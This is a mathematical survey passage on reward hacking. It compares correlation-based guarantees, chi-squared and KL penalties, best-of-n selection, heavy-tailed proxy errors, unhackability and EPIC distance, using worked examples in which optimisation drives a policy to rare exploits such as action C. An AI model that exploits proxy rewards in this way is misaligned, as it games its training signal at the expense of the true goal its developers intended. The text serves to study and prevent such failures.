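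$$\min y\;=\;rx-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{c^2-x^2}$$

The average true reward in the worst case is $M$ plus $V$ times this quantity, so $M$ and $V$ don't affect which policy is best.

The exact worst case and the bound in Theorem 5.1 are positive under the same condition. When $x$ is positive, squaring $rx>\sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{c^2-x^2}$ and collecting terms gives $x^2>(1-r^2)c^2$. The exact worst case also equals $c$ times the cosine of the sum of the two angles, so it is positive when the sum is below 90 degrees.

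The sizes of the guarantees differ, though. Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality only when the policy change is parallel to $\tilde Z-rZ$, which has zero correlation with the true reward. So for an imperfect proxy, Theorem 5.1 is exact only for a policy whose true gain is zero, and too pessimistic for every other policy. For "always A", the exact guarantee is 0.41 instead of 0.33. A policy change in the direction of the proxy has no sideways part, so its true gain is exactly $rc$, whatever the true reward. The largest guaranteed gains per unit of $c$ are therefore 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 for the three correlations in the table above, instead of 0.63, 0.27 and 0.15.

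With only three actions, the worst case is easy to write down. Once the mean and standard deviation of the true reward are fixed, just two true rewards have a correlation of 0.73 with the proxy:

| Action | Proxy reward | True reward in the example | The other possible true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −0.70 |
| C | 3 | −5 | 9.54 |

Someone who knows the proxy, the reference policy and $r$ cannot tell these candidate true rewards apart, even though C is a disaster under one and by far the best action under the other. The guarantee of 0.41 for "always A" is the policy's gain if the last column is the true reward.

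### Training on the guarantee

Designers can also train on the bound directly. Multiplying it by $r\,\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and dropping constants gives the training objective that Laidlaw and colleagues propose:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

The correlation sets the strength of the penalty. There is no penalty at $r=1$, and as $r$ approaches zero the penalty grows until it outweighs the gain from any change to the policy. If the designers have the right values for $r$ and the visit frequencies, the policy that maximises the objective cannot be reward hacking, because its bound is at least as high as the reference policy's bound of zero.

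If a policy moves twice as far from the reference in the same direction, $x$ and $c$ both double, and so does the bound. Under this objective, a direction is therefore worth following either as far as possible or not at all. The usual KL penalty for a small change grows with the square of its size, so some small step towards higher proxy reward always improves the KL-penalized objective.

Liu and colleagues train on the exact worst case instead. Dividing it by $r$ gives $x - \frac{\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\sqrt{c^2-x^2}$. This objective penalises only the sideways part of the change, whereas the objective of Laidlaw and colleagues penalises the whole change.

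In the three-action example, both methods drop B entirely and allow a little of C:

| Objective | Share of A | Share of C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy minus KL penalty, best strength | 73% | 5% | 0.27 |
| Theorem 5.1 | 95% | 5% | 0.71 |
| Exact worst case | 96% | 4% | 0.77 |

The KL penalty does worse because it can only discourage B by raising $\beta$, which multiplies C's probability even faster. The chi-squared penalty is small for abandoning a common action and large for multiplying the probability of a rare one. This is one small example, and experiments would be needed to show whether the advantage holds in trained systems.

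A policy can have a small KL divergence from the reference policy but a large chi-squared divergence. For example, if a policy takes an action 1% of the time that the reference policy takes one time in a million, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, the KL divergence is 0.08 but the chi-squared divergence is 100. A limit on KL divergence therefore gives no guarantee of this kind, even when the correlation is high.

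### Improvements that the bound cannot certify

A policy can be good even if its bound is negative. Laidlaw and colleagues show in Lemma A.3 that for every $r$ strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy improves on the reference in both proxy and true reward, but no policy has a positive bound. At $r=0.5$, their construction could describe a garden robot that chooses whether to water on dry days, which are two thirds of all days, and has nothing to decide on rainy days. The reference policy waters on half of the dry days.

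| Day | Frequency | True reward | Proxy reward | Another true reward with $r=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, robot waters | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dry, robot does not water | 1/3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rainy | 1/3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Watering on every dry day raises both rewards, and no policy has a higher true reward. But the policy change is 60 degrees from the proxy and the proxy is 60 degrees from the true reward, so the sum is 120 degrees and the bound is −0.60. No argument from $r$ alone could guarantee that this policy raises the true reward, because the reward in the last column has the same correlation with the proxy, and under it the robot should never water.

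Much of the proxy's variation here comes from the weather, which the robot can't change. In a single-step problem like this one, we can remove that variation by subtracting from each reward its average in each state under the reference policy. This leaves every comparison between policies the same, because no policy affects how often each state occurs. After the subtraction, the correlation is 1, and the theorem guarantees the full improvement. For a language model, this means measuring $r$ among responses to the same prompt. That requires more data, because people have to score several responses to each prompt, but it removes variation that doesn't come from the model's choices.

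Lemma A.3 is about the worst environments. For every $r$, Laidlaw and colleagues also construct an environment in which the bound can be positive and the policy that maximises it is optimal (Lemma A.4). They conclude that it is hard to say in general when the bound will be useful, and rely on experiments to show that it often is.

The theorem also requires the new policy to do only things that the reference policy sometimes does, so it can't guarantee an improvement that depends on behaviour the reference policy never shows. This requirement is unavoidable because $r$ doesn't depend on the true reward of such behaviour.

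Language models normally give every possible response some positive probability, so they formally meet the requirement. But the bound weakens quickly for rare responses. Suppose a trained model always answers a prompt with one response that the reference model gives one time in a million. Then $c$ is about 1,000, and even at $r=0.9$ the theorem guarantees an improvement only if that response's proxy reward is more than 436 standard deviations above average.

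### Similar actions can lead to different behaviour

The distance $c$ compares how often two policies visit each state and take each action there. Developers training language models usually compare only the probabilities of actions in each state, which is easier but isn't enough in tasks with many steps. In the insulin simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that is only slightly more likely than the reference policy to give a little less insulin at each step. These small differences accumulate until the patient's typical glucose levels are far outside the healthy range.

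Their Theorem A.5 generalises this to any penalty that is a strictly increasing function of the average f-divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. The f-divergences are a family of measures that includes KL and chi-squared. For each such penalty and each $r$ between 0 and 1, there is an environment where a policy scores better than the reference policy on proxy reward minus penalty but earns less true reward.

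In the construction, a controller runs a pump in normal mode and at each step has a small probability of switching it permanently to a fast mode. The true reward is 1 in normal mode and −1 in fast mode, and the proxy reverses these values. The controller spends the rest of its time in other states, where the two rewards agree. If those states make up three quarters of the reference policy's visits, $r$ is 0.5. The new policy doubles the probability of switching at each step. The table shows what happens as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, which effectively makes the task longer.

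| $\gamma$ | Switching probability per step, reference → new | Average KL divergence between actions | Chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% → 20% | 0.0038 | 0.026 | −0.080 |
| 0.99 | 1% → 2% | 0.00033 | 0.028 | −0.083 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% → 0.2% | 0.00003 | 0.028 | −0.083 |

The divergence between actions shrinks towards zero, but the loss of true reward does not, because the smaller change per step acts over more steps. The divergence between occupancy measures stays about the same, and Theorem 5.1 correctly gives no guarantee for the new policy in any row.

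The proof of Theorem A.5 fixes the penalty first and then builds an environment to defeat it. In any single row of the table, a strong enough penalty on the action probabilities would outweigh the gain from the change. So the theorem doesn't show that such penalties are useless, only that their strength can't be chosen from $r$ alone. Theorem 5.1 does allow that choice for penalties on occupancy measures.

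For language models that give a single response to a prompt, every f-divergence between occupancy measures equals the average divergence between the models' responses (Lemma A.6). This is because a model doesn't influence which prompts it receives, so the ratio between two models' visit frequencies for a prompt and response equals the ratio between their probabilities of giving that response. If one treats each token as a separate action, the equality still holds for KL, up to a constant factor (Lemma A.7). That lemma requires a deterministic environment in which only one sequence of actions leads to each state. Text generation satisfies this because the state is the text so far.

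Few other tasks satisfy this condition. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two kinds of closeness to differ once developers trained language models over multi-turn conversations or with tools, because users' replies and tools' outputs then help determine the next state. A small difference in how often an agent runs one command can change everything that follows, like the switch on the pump.

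## Why high correlation can allow reward hacking and low correlation can be harmless

The guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues prove depends on both $r$ and how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. We can infer little from $r$ alone about the policy that optimisation will produce. This is clearest in constructed cases, where we know the true reward of every action.

### Rare exploits

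We can vary how often the reference policy chooses C in the three-action example while keeping A at 50% and all the rewards fixed. B's probability then changes to keep the total at 100%. "Best of $n$" means drawing $n$ actions from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward.

| Share of C | $r$ | Proxy's mean squared error | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing C | Smallest $n$ at which best of $n$ does worse than the reference policy | True reward of the proxy's optimum |
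|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.73 | 0.64 | 299 | 19 | −5 |
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.064 | 2,995 | 184 | −5 |
| 0.01% | 0.997 | 0.0064 | about 30,000 | 1,824 | −5 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | no number is enough | never | −5 |

The correlation $r$ rises a lot from row to row, but the proxy is the same in every row, and fully optimising it still leads to C. When C's share is small, $1 - r$ is about 32 times that share, so $r$ mostly reflects how rarely the reference policy makes the mistake.

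Making C rarer helps against weak optimisation, because best of $n$ picks C whenever it is among the $n$ draws. If each draw has a 1% chance of being C, the average true reward peaks at 0.65 with five draws, and by 19 draws it is below the reference policy's. If the chance is 0.01%, the average reaches 0.99 with 11 draws and doesn't fall below the reference policy's until 1,824 draws.

In the table, a 95% chance of seeing C takes about 16 times as many samples as the number of draws at which selection becomes harmful. Someone who plans to pick the best of 20 responses would therefore want people to score a few hundred first, and more if the possible mistakes are worse than C. A much worse mistake can still leave $r$ high if it is rare enough. If C had a true reward of −50 and a share of 0.01%, $r$ would be 0.88, still higher than in the original example.

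In the last row, the reference policy never chooses C, so the correlation is exactly 1. Best of $n$ is safe here because it only chooses among actions the reference policy takes. Reinforcement learning may still reach C, through exploration or because the policy generalises from other states. In that case, the reference policy's behaviour would have contained no sign of the problem.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses "amplification" to mean that selection or training can make a rare error common. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same effect in models that turn images and instructions into actions. As the number of candidates grew, selection increasingly favoured those with predicted scores that were too high.

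A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows that a highly correlated proxy can allow reward hacking even when nobody has deliberately built in an exploit. In the simulation, a recommendation algorithm adjusts its suggestions to a user whose stated preferences drift towards whatever they have already seen. The proxy, a measure of user satisfaction, underestimates this drift, while the true goal accounts for it correctly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang sampled 100,000 versions of the algorithm, which differed only in the size of their adjustments, and found a correlation of 0.8 between the proxy and the true goal. The version that scored highest on the proxy scored 986 on the true goal, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

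### Disagreement that does no damage

Correlation can be low because the proxy and true rewards differ by an amount that the policy can't change. Suppose a language model receives two kinds of prompt equally often, and for each kind, half its answers are good (true reward 1) and half are bad (true reward −1). The proxy equals the true reward plus an offset that depends only on the prompt, +10 for one kind and −10 for the other, perhaps because the reward model scores some topics higher. The offset varies much more than the true reward, so the correlation is only $r=1/\sqrt{101}=0.10$. But a good answer always scores 2 points more than a bad answer to the same prompt, so optimising the proxy leads the model to give the good answer every time. The average true reward rises from 0 to its maximum of 1.

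The covariance of the two rewards splits into a part between prompts and a part within them:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde R,R)=\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[\tilde R\mid s],\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid s]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde R,R\mid s)\big]$$

When the policy doesn't influence which prompts arrive, only the second part affects optimisation. Here the first part is 0 and the second is 1. For the traffic controller with quiet and busy half-days, the first part was 25 and the second was −0.25, which is why the correlation of 0.98 was misleading.

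As with the garden robot, Theorem 5.1 cannot show that the outcome in the prompt example is good, because the policy would be bad under another true reward with the same $r$. The theorem's bound for "always give the good answer" is −9 standard deviations, and the exact worst case is −0.98.

A weak correlation can still support a guarantee. According to Lemma A.4 of Laidlaw and colleagues, the bound can be useful at any positive $r$. The environment in their proof has one state where the action matters and the two rewards agree, and two states where the action doesn't matter and the rewards have opposite signs. The proof appears to contain an error, because it halves the chi-squared divergence. With the correct value, the bound in this environment is positive only for $r$ above 0.5.

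The lemma is true, and a small change to the prompt example illustrates it. If the offset moves from the proxy to the true reward, the proxy is 1 or −1 according to the answer's quality, and the true reward is that number plus or minus 10. The correlation is still 0.10. But the change from the reference policy to "always give the good answer" now points exactly in the direction of the proxy, and the bound is 0.05 standard deviations, while the actual gain is 0.10. The same result holds for any other $r$, with larger offsets giving smaller correlations. So two proxies with the same $r$ and the same ideal outcome can have bounds of −9 and 0.05, depending on whether the variation that the policy can't control is in the proxy or in the true reward.

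Disagreement between the proxy and true rewards is also harmless in the end if it only concerns answers that the policy will abandon. Suppose four answers have true rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and proxy rewards of 3, 0, 1 and 2. The proxy identifies the best answer and ranks the rest in reverse. If the reference policy gives all four equally often, $r$ is 0.20. If it gives the best answer 5% of the time and the others equally often, $r$ is −0.54, and the reward no longer counts as a correlated proxy. Fully optimising the proxy selects the best answer in both cases.

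The path to that outcome differs, though. With the negative correlation, the exponential reweighting that a KL penalty produces first lowers the average true reward from 1.10 to about 0.95, then raises it towards 3. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible paths as selection by a proxy becomes stronger: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, decline followed by improvement, and immediate decline. For exponential reweighting, a positive covariance within prompts rules out an initial decline, but it doesn't distinguish steady improvement from improvement followed by decline, which is the distinction that matters for reward hacking.

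### When the rewards are jointly normal

In many proxies, the error consists of many small, mostly unrelated mistakes. The proxy and true rewards may then be roughly jointly normal, in which case a positive $r$ is very informative.

Split the standardised true reward as before into a part along the proxy and a remainder, $Z=r\tilde Z+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,W$. In general, $W$ is only uncorrelated with the proxy. If the rewards are jointly normal, it is fully independent of the proxy, so selecting responses by their proxy reward leaves the average of $W$ at zero. Hence

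$$\mathbb{E}[Z\mid\tilde Z]=r\tilde Z$$

The expected true reward is $r$ times the proxy score, even when the score is extreme. If $r$ is positive, selecting for high proxy scores never lowers true reward on average. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so at $r=0.5$, picking the response with the highest proxy score out of 100 raises true reward by about 1.25 standard deviations on average.

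Theorem 5.1 is far more pessimistic about the same selection. To apply it, we need the chi-squared divergence between best of $n$ and the reference policy. If $u$ is the share of the reference policy's responses that a given response beats, then best of $n$ multiplies that response's frequency by $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging the squared relative change over all values of $u$ gives

$$\chi^2=\int_0^1\big(nu^{n-1}-1\big)^2du=\frac{(n-1)^2}{2n-1}$$

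Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that this expression is an upper bound under more general conditions. For $n=100$ it equals 49.25, so the distance $c$ is 7.02. The bound is positive only if $2.51>7.02\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which gives the earlier threshold of 0.93 for 100 draws. At $r=0.5$, the exact worst case that Liu and colleagues derived is a loss of 4.42 standard deviations, whereas the normal case gives a gain of 1.25.

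The gap arises because $r$ measures only the linear part of the relation between the two rewards, and in the worst case $W$ also depends on the proxy score nonlinearly. In the worst case for best of 100 at $r=0.5$, a response one standard deviation above average on the proxy has a true reward 0.96 standard deviations above average, but a response 2.5 above average on the proxy has a true reward 4.9 *below* average. This is action C again, spread over roughly the top 1% of responses. The normal assumption rules out such a drop, while the worst case places it at the high proxy scores that selection favours. Real proxies presumably fall somewhere in between, and nobody can tell where from ordinary responses, because most of them lie near the centre of the distribution.

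Even in the normal case, the correlation *among the selected responses* falls. If $r$ is 0.5 overall, it is only 0.18 among the top 1% by proxy score, but that group's average true reward is 1.33 standard deviations above the mean. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that with normal error this correlation goes to zero, though extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the result to normal errors that are correlated with the true reward, and call the effect benign because the true reward keeps rising. A falling correlation during optimisation is therefore weak evidence of harm unless it drops below zero.

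### Heavy-tailed errors

The outcome changes if the proxy's errors are occasionally enormous. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, as in a power law. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) write the proxy as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is an error independent of it. They ask how the average of $V$ changes when we keep only cases where $U$ exceeds a threshold $t$.

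Their Theorem 6 covers light tails. If $V$ has a finite mean and no upper limit, and the tail of $X$ falls faster than any exponential, the average true reward grows without limit as $t$ rises. Theorem 5 covers heavy tails. It assumes that $V$ has a finite mean, that $X$ is subexponential (a slightly stricter condition than heavy-tailed), and that extreme values of $V$ are much rarer than equally extreme values of $X$. Then

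$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid X+V\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[V]$$

The benefit of selecting for high proxy reward disappears as selection becomes extreme. A huge proxy reward almost always comes from one huge error, and an error independent of the true reward gives no information about it.

Reward hacking can occur even when the correlation is very close to 1. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, the true reward is uniform between 0 and 1, and the proxy's error follows a power law with a standard deviation 1/256 of the true reward's, which makes $r$ about 0.99999. As selection on the proxy becomes stricter, the average true reward rises, then drops sharply and returns to its starting level. They estimate that for power-law errors like this one, the average true reward can start to fall once the share selected is down to about $\sqrt{1/r^2-1}$. By that rule, keeping the top half of the options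 requires a correlation of about 0.9, keeping the top 14% requires 0.99, and keeping the top 1% requires 0.99995.

These figures depend heavily on the true reward having an upper limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that if the true reward also follows a power law, with a heavier tail than the error's, the correlation among the top options goes to 1, so extreme scores mostly reflect high true reward.

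If the error is independent of the true reward, selecting for high proxy scores can fail to raise the average true reward but can't push it below the reference level, however heavy the error's tail. An option with a higher $V$ needs a smaller error to pass any given threshold, so it is at least as likely to pass as an option with a lower $V$. Selection therefore shifts weight towards higher true rewards or leaves it where it was. The same argument applies to best of $n$ and to any other rule that favours higher proxy scores. Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic in their paper's title, but it isn't reward hacking by Definition 4.2, because the average true reward never falls below the reference policy's.

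Heavy tails also make limits on KL divergence ineffective. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy's chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so it scores above 1,000 one time in a billion. A new policy that does so one time in a thousand can raise the average score by more than 1 with a KL divergence of only 0.013. Scoring above a million one time in a million can raise it as much with a KL divergence of 0.00003. In both cases, the true reward barely changes if the proxy's errors are independent of it.

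The chi-squared divergences of these two policies are about a thousand and a million. If the proxy has finite variance, limiting the chi-squared divergence closes this loophole because it caps the proxy gain. Kwa and colleagues also point out that the low-KL policies are just one family of high-scoring policies, and that training with a KL penalty may well find others. They prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error and true reward are independent and light-tailed and the true reward is unbounded.

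### Errors that depend on the true reward

Selection can push the true reward below the reference level only if the error is related to the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think independence probably fails in practice, and a footnote in their paper shows that light tails are then no protection. In their example, the true reward is standard normal, and the proxy adds normal noise with a variance of 4, but only to options whose true reward lies between −1 and 1. Under extreme selection, the average true reward approaches 1, not 0 as they state, because the noisy options with a true reward near 1 need the least noise to reach a high proxy score. Their broader point still holds, since the true reward stops improving even though the error averages zero at every level of true reward.

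If we move the noise to poor options, those with true rewards between −2 and −1, the correlation is 0.80 but extreme selection does harm. The table compares this proxy with a jointly normal one that has the same correlation.

| Share kept, by highest proxy reward | Average true reward, jointly normal | Average true reward, noise on poor options only |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 2.1 | 1.3 |
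| 0.2% | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| 0.05% | 2.9 | −1.0 |

Under mild selection, the two proxies give similar results, and keeping the top 3% produces a large improvement with either one. With the second proxy, the average score falls below the reference level at about the top 0.2% and stays there under any stricter selection. Someone who scored only the top 3% might reasonably expect stricter selection to help further in both cases.

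When the error in the proxy has heavy tails, selecting for high proxy reward can lower the average true reward without limit. Theorem 6 of El-Mhamdi and Hoang describes a case in which the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of true reward, but a heavier tail where the true reward is worse. As selection becomes stricter, the average true reward goes to minus infinity. The error's variance can be arbitrarily small, so this can happen at any correlation below 1.

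Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a related case in which the true reward can't fall below zero and large errors are more likely when it is low. Selection drives the average true reward to zero. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's power-law tail is lighter, because in their construction a lighter tail makes a large error a stronger sign of a very low true reward.

### Low average error and high regret

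Developers who train a reward model usually check its average error on ordinary responses, and this check has the same weakness as $r$. An error of size $\delta$ on a response with frequency $p$ adds only $p\delta^2$ to the mean squared error. In the table of rare exploits, the error on C is always 8, but the mean squared error falls from 0.64 to 0.0064 as C becomes rarer. After full optimisation, the *regret*, the true reward lost compared with the best available policy, is 6 in every row.

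Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much regret a given error permits when a method chooses among a language model's responses to a prompt. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error over the reference policy's responses. Their second quantity is *coverage*, which measures how rare the behaviour of a good policy $\pi^*$ is under the reference policy:

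$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]=1+\chi^2(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

A high value of $C$ means poor coverage. For any method of choosing a response, there is provably a case with regret of at least $\frac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. If the good response has a frequency of 1%, $C$ is 100, and the regret can still be 0.25 when the typical error $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is because a rare response with a high score may be excellent or terrible, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

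Best of $n$ can do much worse than this unavoidable minimum. Up to constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues bound its regret by

$$\frac{C}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

for a fixed reward scale, once $n$ is large enough relative to $C$. More draws make it likelier that a good response is among them, which shrinks the first term. They also bring in rarer responses, where the reward model may be badly wrong, and this increases the second term. For any sufficiently large $n$, Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the regret really does grow like the second term. Even with the ideal $n$, the guarantee scales with $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ instead of $\varepsilon$, so a tenfold reduction in error cuts the regret bound by a factor of less than five.

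A penalty on the chi-squared divergence restores the better rate. The policy that maximises proxy reward minus this penalty multiplies each response's probability by an amount proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, and gives zero probability to responses below it. The exponential reweighting under a KL penalty raises the probability of rare high-scoring responses much more. Huang and colleagues' algorithm samples from the chi-squared-penalised policy without further training. With a suitable penalty strength, its regret is at most a constant times $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, and this bound doesn't worsen as $n$ grows.

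In the three-action example, the chi-squared rule still outperforms the best KL penalty when C's share is 0.01%. With the cutoff at B's proxy reward, it achieves an average true reward of 0.998, compared with 0.91 for the KL penalty. High regret is avoidable in this example because the best action is common. If the only excellent response is one in a million, regularisation strong enough to exclude mistakes like C will usually exclude that response too.

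Choosing less greedily is not always enough to prevent reward hacking. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* tested a softer rule that randomly picks one of 75 candidates, giving higher-scoring ones a greater chance. No single setting was best for both safe task completion and avoiding constraint violations under every type of error, and the benefit is described in the paper as modest.

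### What to check besides the correlation

Most of these failures involve behaviour that scores highly on the proxy but is rare under the reference policy, so having people judge a random sample is an inefficient way to find them. Proxy scores usually cost much less than human judgements. With C at 0.1%, designers could draw 3,000 actions, rank them by proxy reward, and have people judge only the top 20. This would give them a 95% chance of finding C with 20 human judgements instead of 3,000. Ranking would also help with the proxy that is noisy only on poor options, provided the sample is large enough to reach the top 0.2%.

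For language models, designers should rank responses within each prompt, because the top of a ranking across prompts may just contain responses to the prompts with the largest offsets.

Tail shape is harder to establish, because it concerns scores more extreme than any in the sample. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed proxy reward strongly suggests light-tailed error, and designers can examine the proxy's distribution without human judgements. But they need human judgements of high-scoring responses to tell whether the error depends on the true reward.

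Coverage depends on the policy that training produces, so designers can't fully check it beforehand. During training, they can compare how likely the new policy's responses are under the new and reference policies. The original correlation contains almost no information about a response that has become thousands of times more common, so people would have to judge that response directly. They would also have to judge any exploit that the reference policy never performs, which can't be scored until the new policy performs it.

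## Other formal measures of how close a proxy is to the true reward

The correlation $r$ can miss rare mistakes, and it is affected by variation that no policy controls. Several other measures avoid one or both problems by comparing how the two rewards rank policies or whole trajectories. Most of them require designers to know more about the true reward than $r$ does.

### Unhackability

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in opposite orders:

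$$J(\pi,\tilde R)>J(\pi',\tilde R)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi,R)<J(\pi',R)$$

A proxy and a true reward are *unhackable* if no policy has more proxy reward but less true reward than another. Two policies may still have equal reward under one and different reward under the other.

Their example is a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean and earns the total value of the rooms it cleans. The last column below adds the correlation for a reference policy that picks each of the eight possible sets of rooms equally often.

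| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Unhackable? | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Yes | 0.82 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | No | 0.58 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | 0.96 |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | No | 0.91 |

In the second row, the proxy favours cleaning only the attic over cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the attic is worth 1 and the other two together are worth 2. In the last row, it favours cleaning the attic and bedroom over cleaning only the kitchen, although the kitchen is worth 3 and the other two together are worth 2.5. A proxy can safely leave out details if they matter less in total than any single detail it includes.

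A proxy with a higher correlation is not always safer from hacking, since the proxy with $r=0.91$ is hackable and the one with $r=0.82$ is not. The hackable proxy in the last row is still harmless if training optimises it completely, because the robot then cleans every room.

The table assumes that the robot never randomises. If it can, the two rewards in the first row become hackable. In that row, cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen have the same true reward, but cleaning the attic has the higher proxy reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic 1% of the time earns a true reward of 1.01 and a proxy reward of 0.01. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both, so switching to it raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

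Return is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, so rewards can be treated as vectors. Let $R$ and $\tilde R$ be the parts of the true and proxy rewards that affect comparisons between policies, each rescaled to length 1, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. Changing the visit frequencies in the direction $R-\tilde R$ raises the true return in proportion to $1-\cos\theta$ and lowers the proxy return by the same amount. If a policy gives every action some probability, a small change in this direction is always possible. So in every environment, unless $\theta$ is zero, the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

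Skalse and colleagues conclude that, over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The same result holds when considering only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets still contain policies that can be changed slightly in any direction.

With a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a finite environment, a proxy can rank no pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward and still not be equivalent to it. If we gradually turn the true reward into its opposite, two policies must tie before their order can reverse. Stopping at the first new tie gives such a proxy.

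*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which extends the definition to learned models of an environment, corrects the original theorem about finite sets. The original required only two policies with different visit frequencies, which isn't enough because with just two policies the first tie makes the new reward constant. The corrected theorem requires that the policies' visit frequencies don't all lie on one line.

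Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". They chose it because nobody can reliably predict which policies training will pass through, and a guarantee about every pair of policies holds whatever path training takes. Reinforcement learning often settles on a policy that is far from optimal for the proxy, and better optimisation can then change behaviour suddenly. In one simulated running task, researchers found a cartwheeling gait that scored so far above earlier policies that it broke the simulator.

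The drawback is that the definition also counts reversals that are very unlikely to come up in training. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes. It probably won't solve climate change while learning, so it hardly matters that the proxy wouldn't reward it for doing so. They suggest ignoring reversals that lose less than some amount of true reward, or weighting each reversal by the probability that it comes up in training. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also describes a yes-or-no definition as restrictive, and suggests the correlation used by Laidlaw and colleagues as a possible refinement.

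### Removing shaping before measuring correlation

A graded measure should ignore differences that don't affect the ranking of policies. Reward shaping, for example, adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where the *potential* $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. Over an endless trajectory, these terms cancel except for one that depends only on the starting state. All policies start from the same distribution of states, so shaping doesn't change their ranking.

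Shaping can still greatly change a step-by-step correlation. If we ignore discounting, the parcel robot's proxy is its true reward shaped by a potential of 1 while the robot carries the parcel, yet the correlation between the two was −0.33.

The EPIC distance from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* removes shaping by converting each reward to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

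Here $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions. Raising the potential of $s$ by 1 lowers the first term by 1, but it also lowers the average reward for leaving $s$, which the formula subtracts, so the two changes cancel. The potential of $s'$ cancels in the same way, and the last term removes constants. If the formula draws "carrying" and "not carrying" equally often, the parcel rewards become identical:

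| Step | True reward | Proxy reward | Standard form of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the parcel | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Deliver the parcel | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| No change | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms and turns it into a distance:

$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 when $\rho=1$, 0.71 when $\rho=0$ and 1 when $\rho=-1$. It obeys the triangle inequality, which helps when the true reward is hard to evaluate. Designers can measure once how far the true reward is from a stand-in that is easier to evaluate, then compare many candidate rewards with the stand-in.

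Correlations between whole-trajectory returns also need this conversion if trajectories start in different states, because shaping then adds a different amount to each return. Adding the same large potential to both rewards can push the correlation towards 1, and adding opposite potentials can push it towards −1. Any reported correlation between rewards could therefore partly reflect shaping.

EPIC computes $\rho$ over a *coverage distribution* of transitions, which doesn't have to come from any particular policy. In the three-action example, the EPIC distance is 0.37 if the coverage distribution follows the reference policy, but 0.91 if it contains all three actions equally often.

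The coverage distribution also appears in the guarantee. Suppose that the optimal policies for the two rewards never make any transition more than $K$ times as likely as it is under the coverage distribution. Then in terms of the rescaled return $J$, the regret from optimising the proxy is at most

$$16\,K\,\|R\|_2\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}},$$

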